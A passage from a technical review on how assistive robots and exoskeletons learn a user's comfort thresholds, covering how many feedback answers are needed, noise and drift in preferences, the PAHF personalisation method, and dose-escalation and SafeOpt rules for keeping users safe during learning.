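The number of parameters does not explain these counts. COSPAR used 20 trials for one parameter, while Liu and colleagues used 20 comparisons for six. In most of these studies the researchers fixed the number in advance, so it reflects how long they were willing to keep a volunteer walking rather than how many answers the task required. In the study by Schäfer and colleagues, participants decided when to stop. They took 10.9 minutes on average, about 19 seconds per setting, and the most settings anyone tried was seven times the fewest. A system that asks every user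 the same number of questions will stop too early for some and annoy others.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with earlier work, 12 iterations for two parameters and 50 for four, also needs qualification. The dataset from Arens and colleagues confirms the 12, but their device helps people lift objects, not walk, and the figure excludes separate experiments in which people compared levels of assistance to establish which differences they could feel. Lee and colleagues report fewer than 50 queries, so the 50 is an upper limit. Their method also relied on a neural network they had trained on earlier users' preferences, so a new user's count benefits from answers other people had already given.

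The amount of work in each comparison also varies between studies. According to Michigan Engineering's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023), users of the ankle exoskeleton picked one of two settings and then received another suggestion. Liu and colleagues presented two newly chosen settings each time, so 20 comparisons meant walking with up to 40 settings.

### What 20 comparisons can establish

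Liu and colleagues' six parameters are the timing and size of three points on the curve of motor torque over a stride. Twenty comparisons can't determine all six precisely. Placing each within one-fourteenth of its range, the precision of the walking example, would take 6 × 3.81 = 22.8 bits, or 23 error-free answers. If one answer in five were wrong, it would take at least 82 answers. Twenty comparisons would then provide only 5.6 bits, about enough to halve the range of each parameter.

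The method could score 90.7% despite such a rough result because the test was easy. In each validation comparison, the user chose between the optimised torque curve and a random one, so guessing would have scored 50%. Users chose the optimised curve less often when the random one resembled it more closely. The test shows that the method moved towards what people liked, but it doesn't measure how close it got.

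It is also unclear how many validation comparisons there were. Liu and colleagues give the number per trial as two in one place and five in another. Five fits the results better. Five participants making five comparisons in each of two trials at three speeds would give 30 comparisons per participant and 150 overall, which matches the best participant's score of 96.7% (29 out of 30) and the overall 90.7% (136 out of 150). In that case, each participant would have made 120 comparisons during optimisation, 20 per trial. All five participants were young, healthy and already familiar with the exoskeleton.

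Ramella and colleagues used a more demanding test. After 12 comparisons, each of their eight participants chose between the torque profile identified as their preference and a version with one kind of feature changed. In all four failures, where participants chose the altered version, the researchers had changed the rise times, which set how long the torque takes to reach its peak. Users may care less about rise time once the peak comes at the right moment and with the right strength, or 12 answers may have been too few to find out what these users wanted.

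Their algorithm could work with so few answers because it chose from only 40 random profiles for each user. Picking one of 40 takes 5.3 bits of information. If each feature could vary in steps of 0.1, there would be about a hundred billion profiles, and picking one would take 36 bits. The algorithm also used a linear formula, in which more of a feature is either always better or always worse. Such a formula has few weights to learn, but it can't represent someone who likes a medium rise time and dislikes both extremes. Ramella and colleagues list the linear formula as a limitation of their study.

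### A preferred setting is not a threshold

All of these studies searched for a favourite setting rather than a threshold, but the two kinds of search are similar when there is only one scale. If the user prefers whichever speed is closer to her favourite, then choosing 0.6 over 1.2 shows that her favourite is below 0.9. Each comparison halves the range, as a membership question does for a threshold, so an error-free search for a favourite would also take four answers.

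With several parameters, finding a user's threshold is no longer similar to finding their favourite. The favourite is one combination of six values, while the threshold is a boundary that divides all possible combinations into acceptable and unacceptable. For example, a user may tolerate a strong push late in the stride but reject the same push early in it. Mapping that boundary will generally take more answers than finding one good combination inside it, so a designer can't assume that 20 comparisons would be enough.

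*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) comes closer to measuring a threshold. Nine healthy adults took part in its studies of ankle and elbow assistance. Those who walked with the ankle exoskeleton judged how acceptable each setting was for continued walking. For each walking speed, the researchers collected 101 of these judgments and 100 pairwise comparisons. These totals don't show how many answers a system needs, because the researchers set the sequence without regard to the answers and then replayed the recordings to compare learning strategies.

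The recordings are also cleaner than ordinary feedback. When participants preferred the setting they had rated lower, they repeated the rating and the comparison until the two were consistent. A robot in someone's home would have to learn from contradictory answers as well, so it would need more answers in total.

### Users who tire quickly

The studies by Liu, Ramella and Schäfer recruited healthy volunteers, who can walk for 20 minutes without much trouble. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ten adults at the University of Pittsburgh who had partial or complete paralysis from causes such as spinal cord injury or stroke. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen, then used three methods, in varying order, to express their preferences about its speed, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce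 what it was doing.

| Method | Average time | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Chose levels for seven parts of the task |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | Spoke or wrote about each phase |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min, then stopped | Completed about 41 of 153 |

At the participants' pace, the full set of comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. The researchers stopped at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants rated the comparisons as more burdensome than free comments on every scale of a standard workload questionnaire.

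The figure of 153 is the number of possible pairs among 18 options. If a user's preferences are consistent, a system can find her favourite with 17 comparisons by comparing the winner of each pair with the next option. Shankar and colleagues used a method that asks about every pair because preferences can depend on combinations. Someone may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet dislike a fast, silent robot because it startles her. The result is therefore strong evidence against asking people with paralysis about every pair, but weaker evidence against a short, adaptive series of questions. Shankar and colleagues argue that adaptive methods would still ask too much of these users, but their experiment did not test this.

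Free comments took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants rated them less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the comments, mainly because of one participant who had just finished the pairwise comparisons and was exhausted. Comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, so participants could say as much or as little as they wanted.

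Neither of the quick methods produced a threshold in physical units. The robot's settings were low, medium and high, so the designer still has to decide what "low" means in metres per second. Dividing the walking robot's range into three equal bands would make each almost 0.5 metres per second wide. Three levels may be enough for how often a robot speaks, but the elderly user could find one end of a speed band comfortable and the other frightening.

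The participants also judged videos. Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that people give similar feedback on videos and on robots in the same room when the task is simple. That may hold for a robot that puts down a plate, but people can't tell from a video how it feels when a motorised frame pulls on their arms. A four-minute questionnaire could still be worthwhile if the robot uses the answers as a prior and refines it with a few trials.

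### More terms, situations and parameters

The number of answers a robot needs grows with the number of thresholds it has to learn. Three terms, such as "too fast", "too close" and "too hard", in two situations make six thresholds. At 14 answers per threshold, the user has to give 84 answers. If she tries each setting for 19 seconds, the average in Schäfer and colleagues' study, the trials take about 27 minutes, which is too long for one session with a frail person.

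The number of situations a robot has to learn can grow in ways the designer doesn't expect. In the elbow part of *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, participants first did 0, 15 or 30 unassisted curls so that the researchers could study preferences at different levels of fatigue. A robot that treats every combination of surface, tiredness and time of day as a new situation will have too many to learn.

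A system can reduce the number of corrections and questions it needs by carrying over what it has learned. Liu and colleagues found that users' preferred peak torques tended to rise with walking speed, so a system that knows a user's settings at 0.6 and 1.4 metres per second has a reasonable first guess for 1.0. Similarly, the walking robot could start on the ramp with its estimate from the corridor, lower it somewhat and widen the distribution. If the ramp and corridor thresholds are close, it needs only a few answers to confirm that.

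Additional parameters increase the number of questions most when a system tries every combination. Three parameters with three levels each make 27 combinations, and 351 possible pairs of combinations to compare. Asking about each parameter separately takes far fewer questions, but it can miss combinations such as the fast, silent robot. Participants in Schäfer and colleagues' study could adjust several timings before trying them, but they changed only one at a time in 97.5% of cases. People seem to find one change easier to judge than several at once, though changing one at a time may lead them to overlook a better combination.

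### What brings the count down

A good prior reduces the number of answers needed by ruling out part of the range in advance. If the robot has reason to believe that θ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 metres per second, it needs two error-free answers instead of four, or about seven instead of 14 if one in five is wrong. The reduction is smaller on the smooth curve, where a prior with a standard deviation of 0.15 replaces about two of the 16 well-placed answers needed for a standard error of 0.05. This is because the prior mostly replaces early questions, which the user would have answered reliably anyway. But those questions concern speeds far from her threshold, so skipping them can spare her some frightening trials.

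The designer can also leave out questions that everyone would answer in much the same way. Participants in the remote-control study adjusted four timings, one of which varied much less between people than the others. Schäfer and colleagues suggest narrowing its range or fixing its value to shorten the procedure.

Accepting a less precise estimate saves more questions. The formula for the smooth curve gives 16 answers for a standard error of 0.05 metres per second but only about four for 0.1. Whether the less precise estimate is good enough depends on what the robot does with it. When Schäfer and colleagues shifted users' preferred timings by up to 8% of a stride, the energy the exoskeleton saved them didn't change significantly. More exact timings would therefore have saved little extra energy, although users might still have noticed a difference in comfort.

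Precision beyond what the user can feel has little benefit. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects reliably, often defined as the change that people judge correctly 75% of the time. When two settings are that close, a quarter of the answers about which is stronger are wrong, and each answer provides at most 0.19 bits of information. For even closer settings, the answers approach chance. Arens and colleagues measured just-noticeable differences for lifting and lowering assistance and used them to avoid wasting comparisons. Tucker and colleagues had already spaced COSPAR's settings according to what users could distinguish, and Ramella and colleagues used a pilot study to choose the number of profiles and the size of the steps between them.

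A system can also let users say that they feel no difference between two settings. Liu and colleagues recorded this reply as one vote for each setting. This leaves the estimated difference unchanged but makes the system more certain that the difference is small, so the system usually moves on to another pair. Forcing the user to choose would have added a random answer.

The just-noticeable difference and the width of the borderline range are separate quantities. The elderly user may feel that 0.78 metres per second is faster than 0.70 and still be unsure whether either is too fast. Spacing the test speeds by what she can feel avoids asking her to compare speeds she can't tell apart, but it doesn't make her answers near θ consistent.

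## Why the same user gives different answers

Suppose the elderly user has walked at 0.6 metres per second for two weeks without complaint, and on Thursday she says "too fast" at that speed. Her threshold may still be 0.7 and the complaint may be response noise, since her response curve has her objecting at 0.6 about 12% of the time. Or the floor may have been wet, in which case she was judging a different situation and the estimate for a dry corridor is still right. Or she may have fallen on Wednesday and now want to go slower everywhere, which would be drift, a real change in her threshold over time. The robot should react differently in each case, even though it hears the same words.

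### Noise, situation and drift

| Cause | Pattern in the answers | Remedy | Harm if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response noise | Contradictions near θ, in no particular order | Average the answers | Blends two real thresholds into one that suits neither |
| Different situation | Answers change with the conditions and change back | Keep a threshold for each situation | Leaves too few answers for each estimate |
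| Drift | Answers change at some date and stay changed | Discount old answers | Discards good evidence and follows the latest odd answer |

Averaging a user's answers causes the most error when her threshold depends on the situation. Suppose her threshold is 0.7 in the corridor and 0.5 on the ramp, and she spends equal time on each. A robot that pools her answers settles near 0.6, where she objects 12% of the time in the corridor and 88% of the time on the ramp. Overall she objects half the time, so she looks like an erratic user with a threshold of 0.6. Further answers only narrow the robot's estimate around 0.6.

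The opposite mistake is to invent situations to explain noise. In the earlier example, 16 well-placed answers gave a standard error of 0.05 metres per second. If the robot divides them equally among four situations when there is really only one, the standard error in each is 0.1 metres per second.

A simple way to discount old reports is to give each one 90% of the weight of the next. Suppose the robot has 50 numerical reports averaging 0.7 when a fall lowers her threshold to 0.4. After seven new reports, a plain average is still 0.66, while the discounted average has fallen to 0.54. But the discounted average never becomes more precise than a plain average of 19 reports, no matter how many she gives. Discounting also works badly for situations that recur. If she uses the ramp once a month, her earlier reports about it have lost much of their weight by her next visit, and the robot sets off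 too fast again.

The speed she objects to is a clue to the cause. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% probability that her threshold has dropped from 0.7 to 0.4 since yesterday. One objection at 0.6 raises that probability only to 8%, because she sometimes objects at 0.6 even with a threshold of 0.7. A second in a row raises it to 41%, and a third to 85%. A single objection at 0.4 would raise it from 1% to 67%, because with a threshold of 0.7 she would object at that speed only about one time in 400.

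This calculation leaves out the wet floor, which would explain an objection at 0.4 just as well as a fall would. The robot can distinguish the two explanations by returning to the dry corridor, where she should give her old answers if the wet floor was the only reason she objected. Asking her what is different today is quicker, and it spares her a second unpleasant trial if she has had a fall.

### How often people contradict themselves

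Verheyen and colleagues asked sixty students to judge whether 132 items belonged to given categories, then asked them again a month later. The students changed their answers for 16% of the items in ordinary categories, such as sports and tools, and for 19% in improvised ones, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Two earlier studies of ordinary categories had found 12% and 10%. Only eight items received the same answer both times from every student, and all eight were clear members of their category, such as goldfish and hammers.

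An S-shaped response curve predicts this pattern, in which most contradictions fall close to the threshold. Verheyen and colleagues chose mainly borderline items, so a user whose robot stays well below her threshold should contradict herself less often than the students did. With only two sessions, it is also impossible to tell how much of the change was noise and how much was drift. A third session would help, because a student who had drifted would give answers closer to those from the second session than to those from the first.

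Some students had changed their criterion rather than their threshold. For each category, a statistical model divided the participants into two groups according to which items they tended to accept. For sports, one group might look for competition and the other for physical effort. Between sessions, 73% of the students switched groups in at least one of the six categories. In each category, however, only 12% to 28% of those who had contradicted themselves had switched groups. The researchers had also picked categories that people were already known to judge by two criteria.

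None of the three remedies in the table works when the user's criterion changes. A complaint about force on Monday and one about a sudden onset on Tuesday are on different scales, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. The robot needs to ask an open question to tell them apart.

### Rising and falling speeds

People's answers also depend on the order in which they see a series of values. In *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) had people name the colours of squares that ran in small steps from green to blue or from yellow to orange. People gave up the first label early, switching from "green" to "blue" sooner in a series that started with green. This effect, called enhanced contrast, is the reverse of the hysteresis the researchers were looking for, in which people keep the first label for longer than usual.

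The effect appeared when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no to one name, but not when they matched colours without naming them. It therefore seems to come from applying the words rather than from seeing the colours differently. Égré and his co-authors propose that people have a loose and a strict standard for using a word. A borderline shade is both green and blue by the loose standard and neither by the strict one, so a speaker can switch from one colour name to the other at different points without making a mistake.

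Suppose speed works the same way for the elderly user. As the robot speeds up from a comfortable pace, she might say "too fast" at 0.65, and as it slows down from an uncomfortable one, she might say "fine" at 0.75. A robot that always speeds up gradually would only find 0.65. Its readings would be consistent, so averaging them would make the estimate more certain without removing the bias. With hysteresis, the two values would be swapped, and the same robot would settle on 0.75, which is the more dangerous error. We can't tell from results for coloured squares which of these happens on a moving frame, where the user's balance is involved as well as her choice of words.

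Slow reactions can produce a false hysteresis, in which the user's threshold appears to depend on whether the robot is speeding up or slowing down. If the robot gains 0.1 metres per second every second and the user takes a second to speak, the robot records her objection at a speed 0.1 metres per second too high. When it slows down at the same rate, it records her approval 0.1 metres per second too low. A designer can check for this by halving the acceleration, which halves the error due to delay but should leave most of any real hysteresis.

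The bias does no harm if the robot only speeds up gradually, because it then needs the threshold measured with rising speeds. The bias matters when the robot has to slow down, for instance from the pace for crossing a road to the pace for a corridor. The up-and-down staircase from the previous section tests both rising and falling speeds. A gentler version starts some trials just above the current estimate, so that the user never has to begin at an alarming speed.

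### Politeness, habituation and silence

People also soften their answers to be polite. In experiments from the 1990s, people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when another computer or a paper questionnaire did. Users could be similarly polite to a walking robot that asks "was that comfortable?", and asking on a separate tablet may produce franker answers.

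Much of the other evidence comes from experiments in which people train a software agent by rewarding or criticising what it does. The review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that such feedback tends to be more positive than the agent's performance warrants. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a training strategy in which people praise an imperfect action because it is an improvement, then criticise the same action once the agent has learned it. If the walking robot slows from 1.0 to 0.85 metres per second, the elderly user may say "good", then call 0.85 too fast the next day. Her answers are consistent if "good" meant "better than before". The robot should store her remark as a comparison between the two speeds, not as approval of 0.85.

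Habituation is a real change in what a user will accept, but it resembles resignation because both lead to fewer complaints. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) reports that after about 30 minutes of working beside a robot arm, people paused less and moved more freely while the arm was moving. The arm's speed made no significant difference to their comfort, but it was fairly slow and never failed or changed speed suddenly. All of these users had a technical or scientific background, so a frail user may take longer to adjust.

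In a six-week trial with seven people, each participant used a remote control to set how near a mobile robot came. Preferences mostly changed between the first and second visits. One person went from 0.68 metres to 0.52 and then stayed between 0.53 and 0.57. A designer might therefore give the first session little weight and later ones nearly full weight. Another participant's distance kept shrinking, from 0.60 to 0.29 metres in four weeks, but this may not show a change in preference, because he had started keeping his hand out of the sensors' view after someone pointed out that the robot was reacting to it.

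Silence is harder to interpret than any of these answers. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study of a robot that made coffee, people volunteered information about 58% of its errors, which included dropping the capsule and serving plain hot water. People may well comment less often on a subtler problem, such as a speed that is slightly too high. Smiling was among the most common reactions to an error, so a robot that reads a smile as approval can mistake an error for a success. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who trained an agent gave far less feedback after the early part of training, so an hour of silence late in a session is weak evidence that the user is satisfied.

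People also differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, criticise earlier algorithms for assuming that everyone gives feedback the same way. Some trainers say nothing when the agent is right, and others when it is wrong. In the five-value example, silence at 0.6 metres per second raises the mean estimate to 0.74 if the user speaks only to complain, but lowers it to 0.46 if she speaks only to praise. A robot that considers both habits equally likely learns nothing from her silence, because the two effects cancel.

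The robot therefore has to learn the user's habit as well as her threshold. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* presents algorithms that do this for software agents, and reports that interpreting a lack of feedback correctly can make learning much faster. More simply, a robot could announce that it will take silence to mean the speed is fine. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which telling trainers how the agent would interpret their silence changed what they meant by it. This approach relies on the user remembering the announcement and being willing to speak up.

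Silence is sometimes a more reliable sign that the user agrees. *Bsmooth* (2016) measured how often people accepted a system's default interpretation of a search term, and found a bias of only about 5% towards leaving the default alone, whether it was good or bad. Changing a setting on a screen takes little effort and offends nobody, whereas complaining to a carer's robot in the middle of a walk may take more effort and cause offence.

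A user who complains about high speeds but never says "too slow" biases the robot's estimate downward. Suppose a simple robot slows by 0.05 metres per second after every "too fast" and speeds up by the same amount after every "too slow". If the user never says "too slow", each untypical objection lowers the speed permanently. The athlete would accept 1.8, but if the robot starts at 0.7 and he is too polite to complain, it can stay at 0.7 for years. His silence is evidence against thresholds below 0.7, but he would be just as silent with a threshold of 1.0 as with one of 1.8, so the robot has only its prior for judging between higher thresholds. It has to try slightly higher speeds or ask "the same pace, or a little faster?", which lets him choose a faster pace without criticising anything.

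### Asking first and correcting afterwards

Drift poses a particular problem for a robot that asks questions only when it is uncertain, because an out-of-date estimate can look very certain. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, address this with a method called PAHF, developed at Meta with researchers from Princeton and Duke. It keeps a memory of short notes for each user and works in three steps:

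1. Before acting, the agent looks for notes relevant to the request. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks a question and stores the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer it has just received.
3. If the user corrects the result, a language model decides whether the remark contains a lasting preference. "Actually, I like Sprite most now" does, and the agent revises its memory. "Thank you" doesn't.

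Two propositions explain why the agent needs both questions and corrections. Proposition 1 concerns drift. In a simple example, a user asks for a drink 100 times, and their favourite switches from Coke to Sprite at some random point. The agent never asks which they want, because its notes give a clear answer each time. If it also ignores corrections, then even knowing that a switch will come, it can do no better than bring Coke for the first 50 requests and Sprite for the last 50, which is wrong 25 times on average. The average number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests. An agent that updates its memory after the first complaint makes only one mistake per switch.

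Proposition 2 concerns requests that the agent detects it can't interpret. For example, a new user asks for her favourite drink, and the agent has no notes about her. An agent that learns only from corrections has to guess, so it keeps making avoidable mistakes on such requests. If it asks first, each well-chosen question with *m* possible answers cuts the chance of a wrong action to at most 1/*m* of what it was.

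Together these results limit the expected number of mistakes to the order of

K + γ · T · m^(−k).

*T* is the number of requests, and *K* is the maximum number of times the user's preferences switch during them. γ is the fraction of requests that are ambiguous given what the agent knows, *m* is the number of possible answers to each question, and *k* is the number of questions the agent may ask before acting on an ambiguous request. "Of the order of" means up to a constant factor, which is one in the proof. Suppose there are 1,000 requests and three switches, a fifth of the requests are ambiguous, and each question has four possible answers. The limit is then 3 + 200/4 = 53 mistakes if the agent asks one question per ambiguous request, and 3 + 200/16 = 15.5 if it asks two. The limit includes the three mistakes due to switches however many questions the agent asks.

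The proof assumes truthful answers and corrections that reveal the right action. "I like Sprite most now" reveals the right action, but "too fast" gives only a direction. After a fall, the walking robot would have to search for the new threshold, and *K* would count searches instead of single mistakes. The first proposition also depends on the agent asking only when it sees an ambiguity. A robot that asked "is this still a good pace?" once a week, however confident it was, could detect drift without waiting for a complaint.

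Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on simulated household tasks, such as fetching a drink or putting something on the right shelf, and on online shopping. The agent could ask at most one question per task. After a period of learning, they tested it without any feedback, then changed the users' preferences, let the agent learn again and tested it a second time. The percentages of tasks it completed correctly were:

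| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. Once it had stored confident notes, it rarely asked anything, even though the notes were now wrong. In the shopping tasks, however, the same agent did better after the change than before. In both settings, corrections alone came within about 3.5 percentage points of the full method, and in the household tasks after the change, the gap was smaller than the standard error. Questions mainly reduced mistakes early on, before the memory had filled up.

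The users in these tests were language models playing characters, with fixed rules to judge the purchases. They had preferences among drinks, shelves and product features, but no physical thresholds. The changes in the household tasks were also extreme. For example, a character who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. By contrast, walking speed in the Irish sample fell by only about two centimetres per second for each year of age. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. If it controlled the walking robot, it could mistake noise for drift and rewrite a correct note after one untypical "too fast" at 0.6.

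### How widely to apply a correction

When the elderly user says "too fast" on the ramp, she may be correcting the robot only for this moment, because she is carrying a cup of tea. The correction may also apply to all ramps, because they frighten her, or to her walking in general. She has to repeat herself on every new slope if the robot applies the correction too narrowly, but if it applies it too widely, a complaint about a full cup makes her walk too slowly in the corridor for weeks.

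Liang and colleagues illustrate the second error with a user, Kate, who says she likes Coke. The next day the agent brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The original note was correct but too broad. PAHF's memory could also cause the reverse error, because it merges a new note with an old one when their wording is similar enough. "Too fast on the ramp" might then replace a correct note about the corridor unless the merged text keeps both conditions.

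The robot can also use the hierarchical model behind the first guess to decide how much a correction in one situation should change its estimates for others. This effect should shrink as it learns the user's general level. Suppose thresholds vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.30 metres per second, and between situations for the same person with a standard deviation of 0.10. A new user's correction on the ramp should then move the estimate for an untried situation 90% as far as the estimate for the ramp, because 0.30² / (0.30² + 0.10²) = 0.9. After some weeks, the robot's uncertainty about her general level may have shrunk to 0.05. The same formula then gives 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2, so the estimate for an untried situation should move only 20% as far as the estimate for the ramp.

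Users can often say which conditions their answers depend on. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five older adults about which household tasks a robot should do and when. One was happy for it to put away pots and pans, but not while she was asleep. Another didn't mind it folding laundry but disliked having it move around her in the narrow space by the closet. Their system, TAACo, stores such conditions with the preference, along with any reason the user gives.

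Knowing the reason for a preference helps the system decide how widely to apply it. If someone keeps the robot away from the stove because of the fire risk, the preference applies to every task that involves a stove, but if they are particular about cooking, it applies to tasks that involve food. Patel and Chernova calculate that without this generalisation, the five people would have needed an average of 76.5 separate rules for every 100 scenarios. After 40 pieces of feedback, TAACo predicted their preferences 16% more accurately than GPT-4. It predicts who should do a task and when, but not how fast or how hard to do it. Five people are also too few to show how well it would work for others.

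The interviewers asked each person directly whether they would answer differently under certain conditions. A user gripping the handles on a slope is unlikely to offer that information unprompted. Once she is back on level ground, the robot can ask, "Only on the ramp, or everywhere?"

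## Keeping the user safe while the estimate is still wrong

While the walking robot is learning the elderly user's threshold, it will sometimes move faster than she can tolerate and sometimes slower than she would like. Moving too fast is the more serious error. Her threshold is 0.7 metres per second, so walking a 50-metre corridor at 0.5 takes her about 29 seconds longer than it needs to. At 0.9 she saves about 16 seconds but may fall. She can complain about a slow pace at any point in the corridor, but she may not complain about a fast one until after she has stumbled.

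Speech is also a slow way to stop a machine. If a user takes one second to say "too fast" and the robot takes two more to interpret the words, a robot moving at 0.9 metres per second covers 2.7 metres before it begins to slow down. Some users can't object in time. A stroke survivor with aphasia, which impairs language, may not find the words, and someone with no feeling in a leg won't notice that an exoskeleton strap is pressing too hard. For these users the designer needs a lower starting value and a signal that doesn't depend on a complaint, such as a pressure sensor under the strap.

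### A rule from cancer trials

Doctors face a similar problem when they first give a new cancer drug to people. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, which causes unacceptable side effects in a chosen proportion of patients. In 1998, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a rule for this search called escalation with overdose control. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* explains that they proposed it because an earlier Bayesian method exposed more patients to toxic doses.

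*GUIP1*, a description of software for planning such trials, sets out the rule. Before each new patient, the researchers calculate the probability that a dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose, given all the results so far. They then give the highest dose for which this probability stays within a tolerance they fixed in advance. For the walking robot, the rule becomes

speed = the highest *v* for which P(θ < *v* | feedback so far) ≤ tolerance.

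In the five-value example, the robot adds up the probabilities of all thresholds below the speed it is considering:

| Speed (m/s) | Risk of exceeding θ before any feedback | Risk after "too fast" at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 90% | over 99% |

The opening speed of 0.6 carried a 30% risk, so a designer with a tolerance of 25% would have started the robot at 0.4. After the complaint, a 25% tolerance still allows 0.4, but a 5% tolerance allows only 0.2. The risk at 0.2 is zero only because the list of thresholds is short. Some users may object even to 0.2, so a careful designer would include lower values.

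The tolerance follows from how unequal the errors are. Suppose that going too fast by some amount is *k* times as bad as going too slow by the same amount, and consider raising the speed very slightly. With probability *p*, the user's threshold is already below the current speed, and the rise does *k* units of harm. With probability 1 − *p*, her threshold is higher and the rise does one unit of good. Raising the speed is worthwhile as long as 1 − *p* is greater than *k* · *p*, so the best speed is the one at which

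*p* = 1 / (1 + *k*).

A 25% tolerance therefore suits a user for whom going too fast is three times as bad as going too slow by the same amount, and a 5% tolerance suits one for whom it is 19 times as bad. If both errors merely annoy the athlete equally, *k* is 1 and his robot can take a 50% risk.

The chance of a complaint can exceed the 5% tolerance, because the user objects half the time at θ itself and sometimes below it. In the example, the chance that she objects at 0.2 metres per second is about 15%, mainly because 0.2 may itself be her threshold. The designer can apply the rule to a stricter limit, such as the speed at which she objects one time in twenty. With a steepness of 10, that speed is 0.29 metres per second below θ, and the 25% tolerance then allows only about 0.1 metres per second instead of 0.4.

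The rule limits the average number of overdoses, so at a tolerance of 5%, a series of 20 trials contains at most one trial above the threshold on average. In a drug trial these overdoses affect different patients, but the robot's trials all involve the same person. Most users may never experience an excessive speed, while a user with an unusually low threshold experiences several.

This average also holds only if the prior is right. For example, the prior for people over 65 in which age was confused with frailty has a mean of 1.05 metres per second. If its standard deviation is 0.30, a 5% tolerance starts the elderly user at 0.56, safely below her threshold, but if it is 0.05, the same tolerance starts her at 0.97.

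### Extra rules for when the model is wrong

Trial designers often add restrictions that don't rely on the probabilities. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial of two drugs together in which the researchers never more than doubled the dose of the new drug. They increased only one thing at a time, and they didn't increase either dose if a patient in the latest group had a dose-limiting reaction. The walking robot could follow the same rules by going from 0.2 to at most 0.4 metres per second, never raising its speed and acceleration together, and never speeding up straight after a complaint.

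That last restriction is needed because the tolerance can change during a trial. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, note that some researchers keep it fixed and others vary it, and that some versions of the method can recommend incoherent increases. Suppose the designer starts the robot with a low tolerance and raises it as the user gets accustomed to the machine. If she complains that the robot is too fast just as the tolerance goes up, the higher tolerance may outweigh her complaint and make the robot speed up.

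A mild complaint can also be a reason for caution. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024), in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, use moderate side effects as well as severe ones to choose the next dose. They increase the dose less after a moderate reaction than after a mild one. Similarly, the robot could increase its speed less after "a bit fast, but fine" than after "fine".

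Side effects may take weeks to appear, and the original rule only records whether one occurred within a set period. In *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity*, Tighiouart, Liu and Rogatko (2014) developed a version that uses the time when the side effect occurs. A walking speed can have delayed effects too. If the user has walked ten metres at 0.6 without complaint, the robot has little evidence about whether she can keep that pace for fifty, so it shouldn't count those ten metres as a full trial.

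Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the rule works in practice. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) report in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* that the United States Food and Drug Administration rejected a proposal to use it in 2012 and imposed a variation of the traditional step-by-step method. In their simulations, the imposed method performed poorly compared with three versions of overdose control. Because Rogatko helped invent the rule and simulated patients behave as researchers program them to, the result supports the logic of the method more than its safety with real people.

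### Exploring from a safe start

Overdose control uses a prior over one threshold. An alternative is to start from a setting already known to be safe and move outwards in small steps. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt searches for the best setting while trying to avoid any setting whose score would fall below a fixed level.

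Suppose the elderly user rates her comfort from 0 to 10 after each trial, and the designer treats any speed that she would rate below 4 as unacceptable. The designer has to supply at least one safe speed to start from and a constant *L*, the most that her rating can change for each metre per second of extra speed. SafeOpt estimates a range of plausible ratings for each speed it has tried. It then certifies a new speed *v*′ as safe if, for some speed *v* that it has already certified,

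lowest plausible rating at *v* − *L* · |*v*′ − *v*| ≥ 4.

If her plausible ratings at 0.4 metres per second run from 6.5 to 7.5 and *L* is 10, SafeOpt can certify speeds up to 0.65 metres per second, because 6.5 − 10 × 0.25 = 4. Among the certified speeds that might be her favourite or might help to certify more speeds, it tests the one whose rating is most uncertain. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) points out that with a single setting, such as speed, the certified values always form one interval that grows at its ends.

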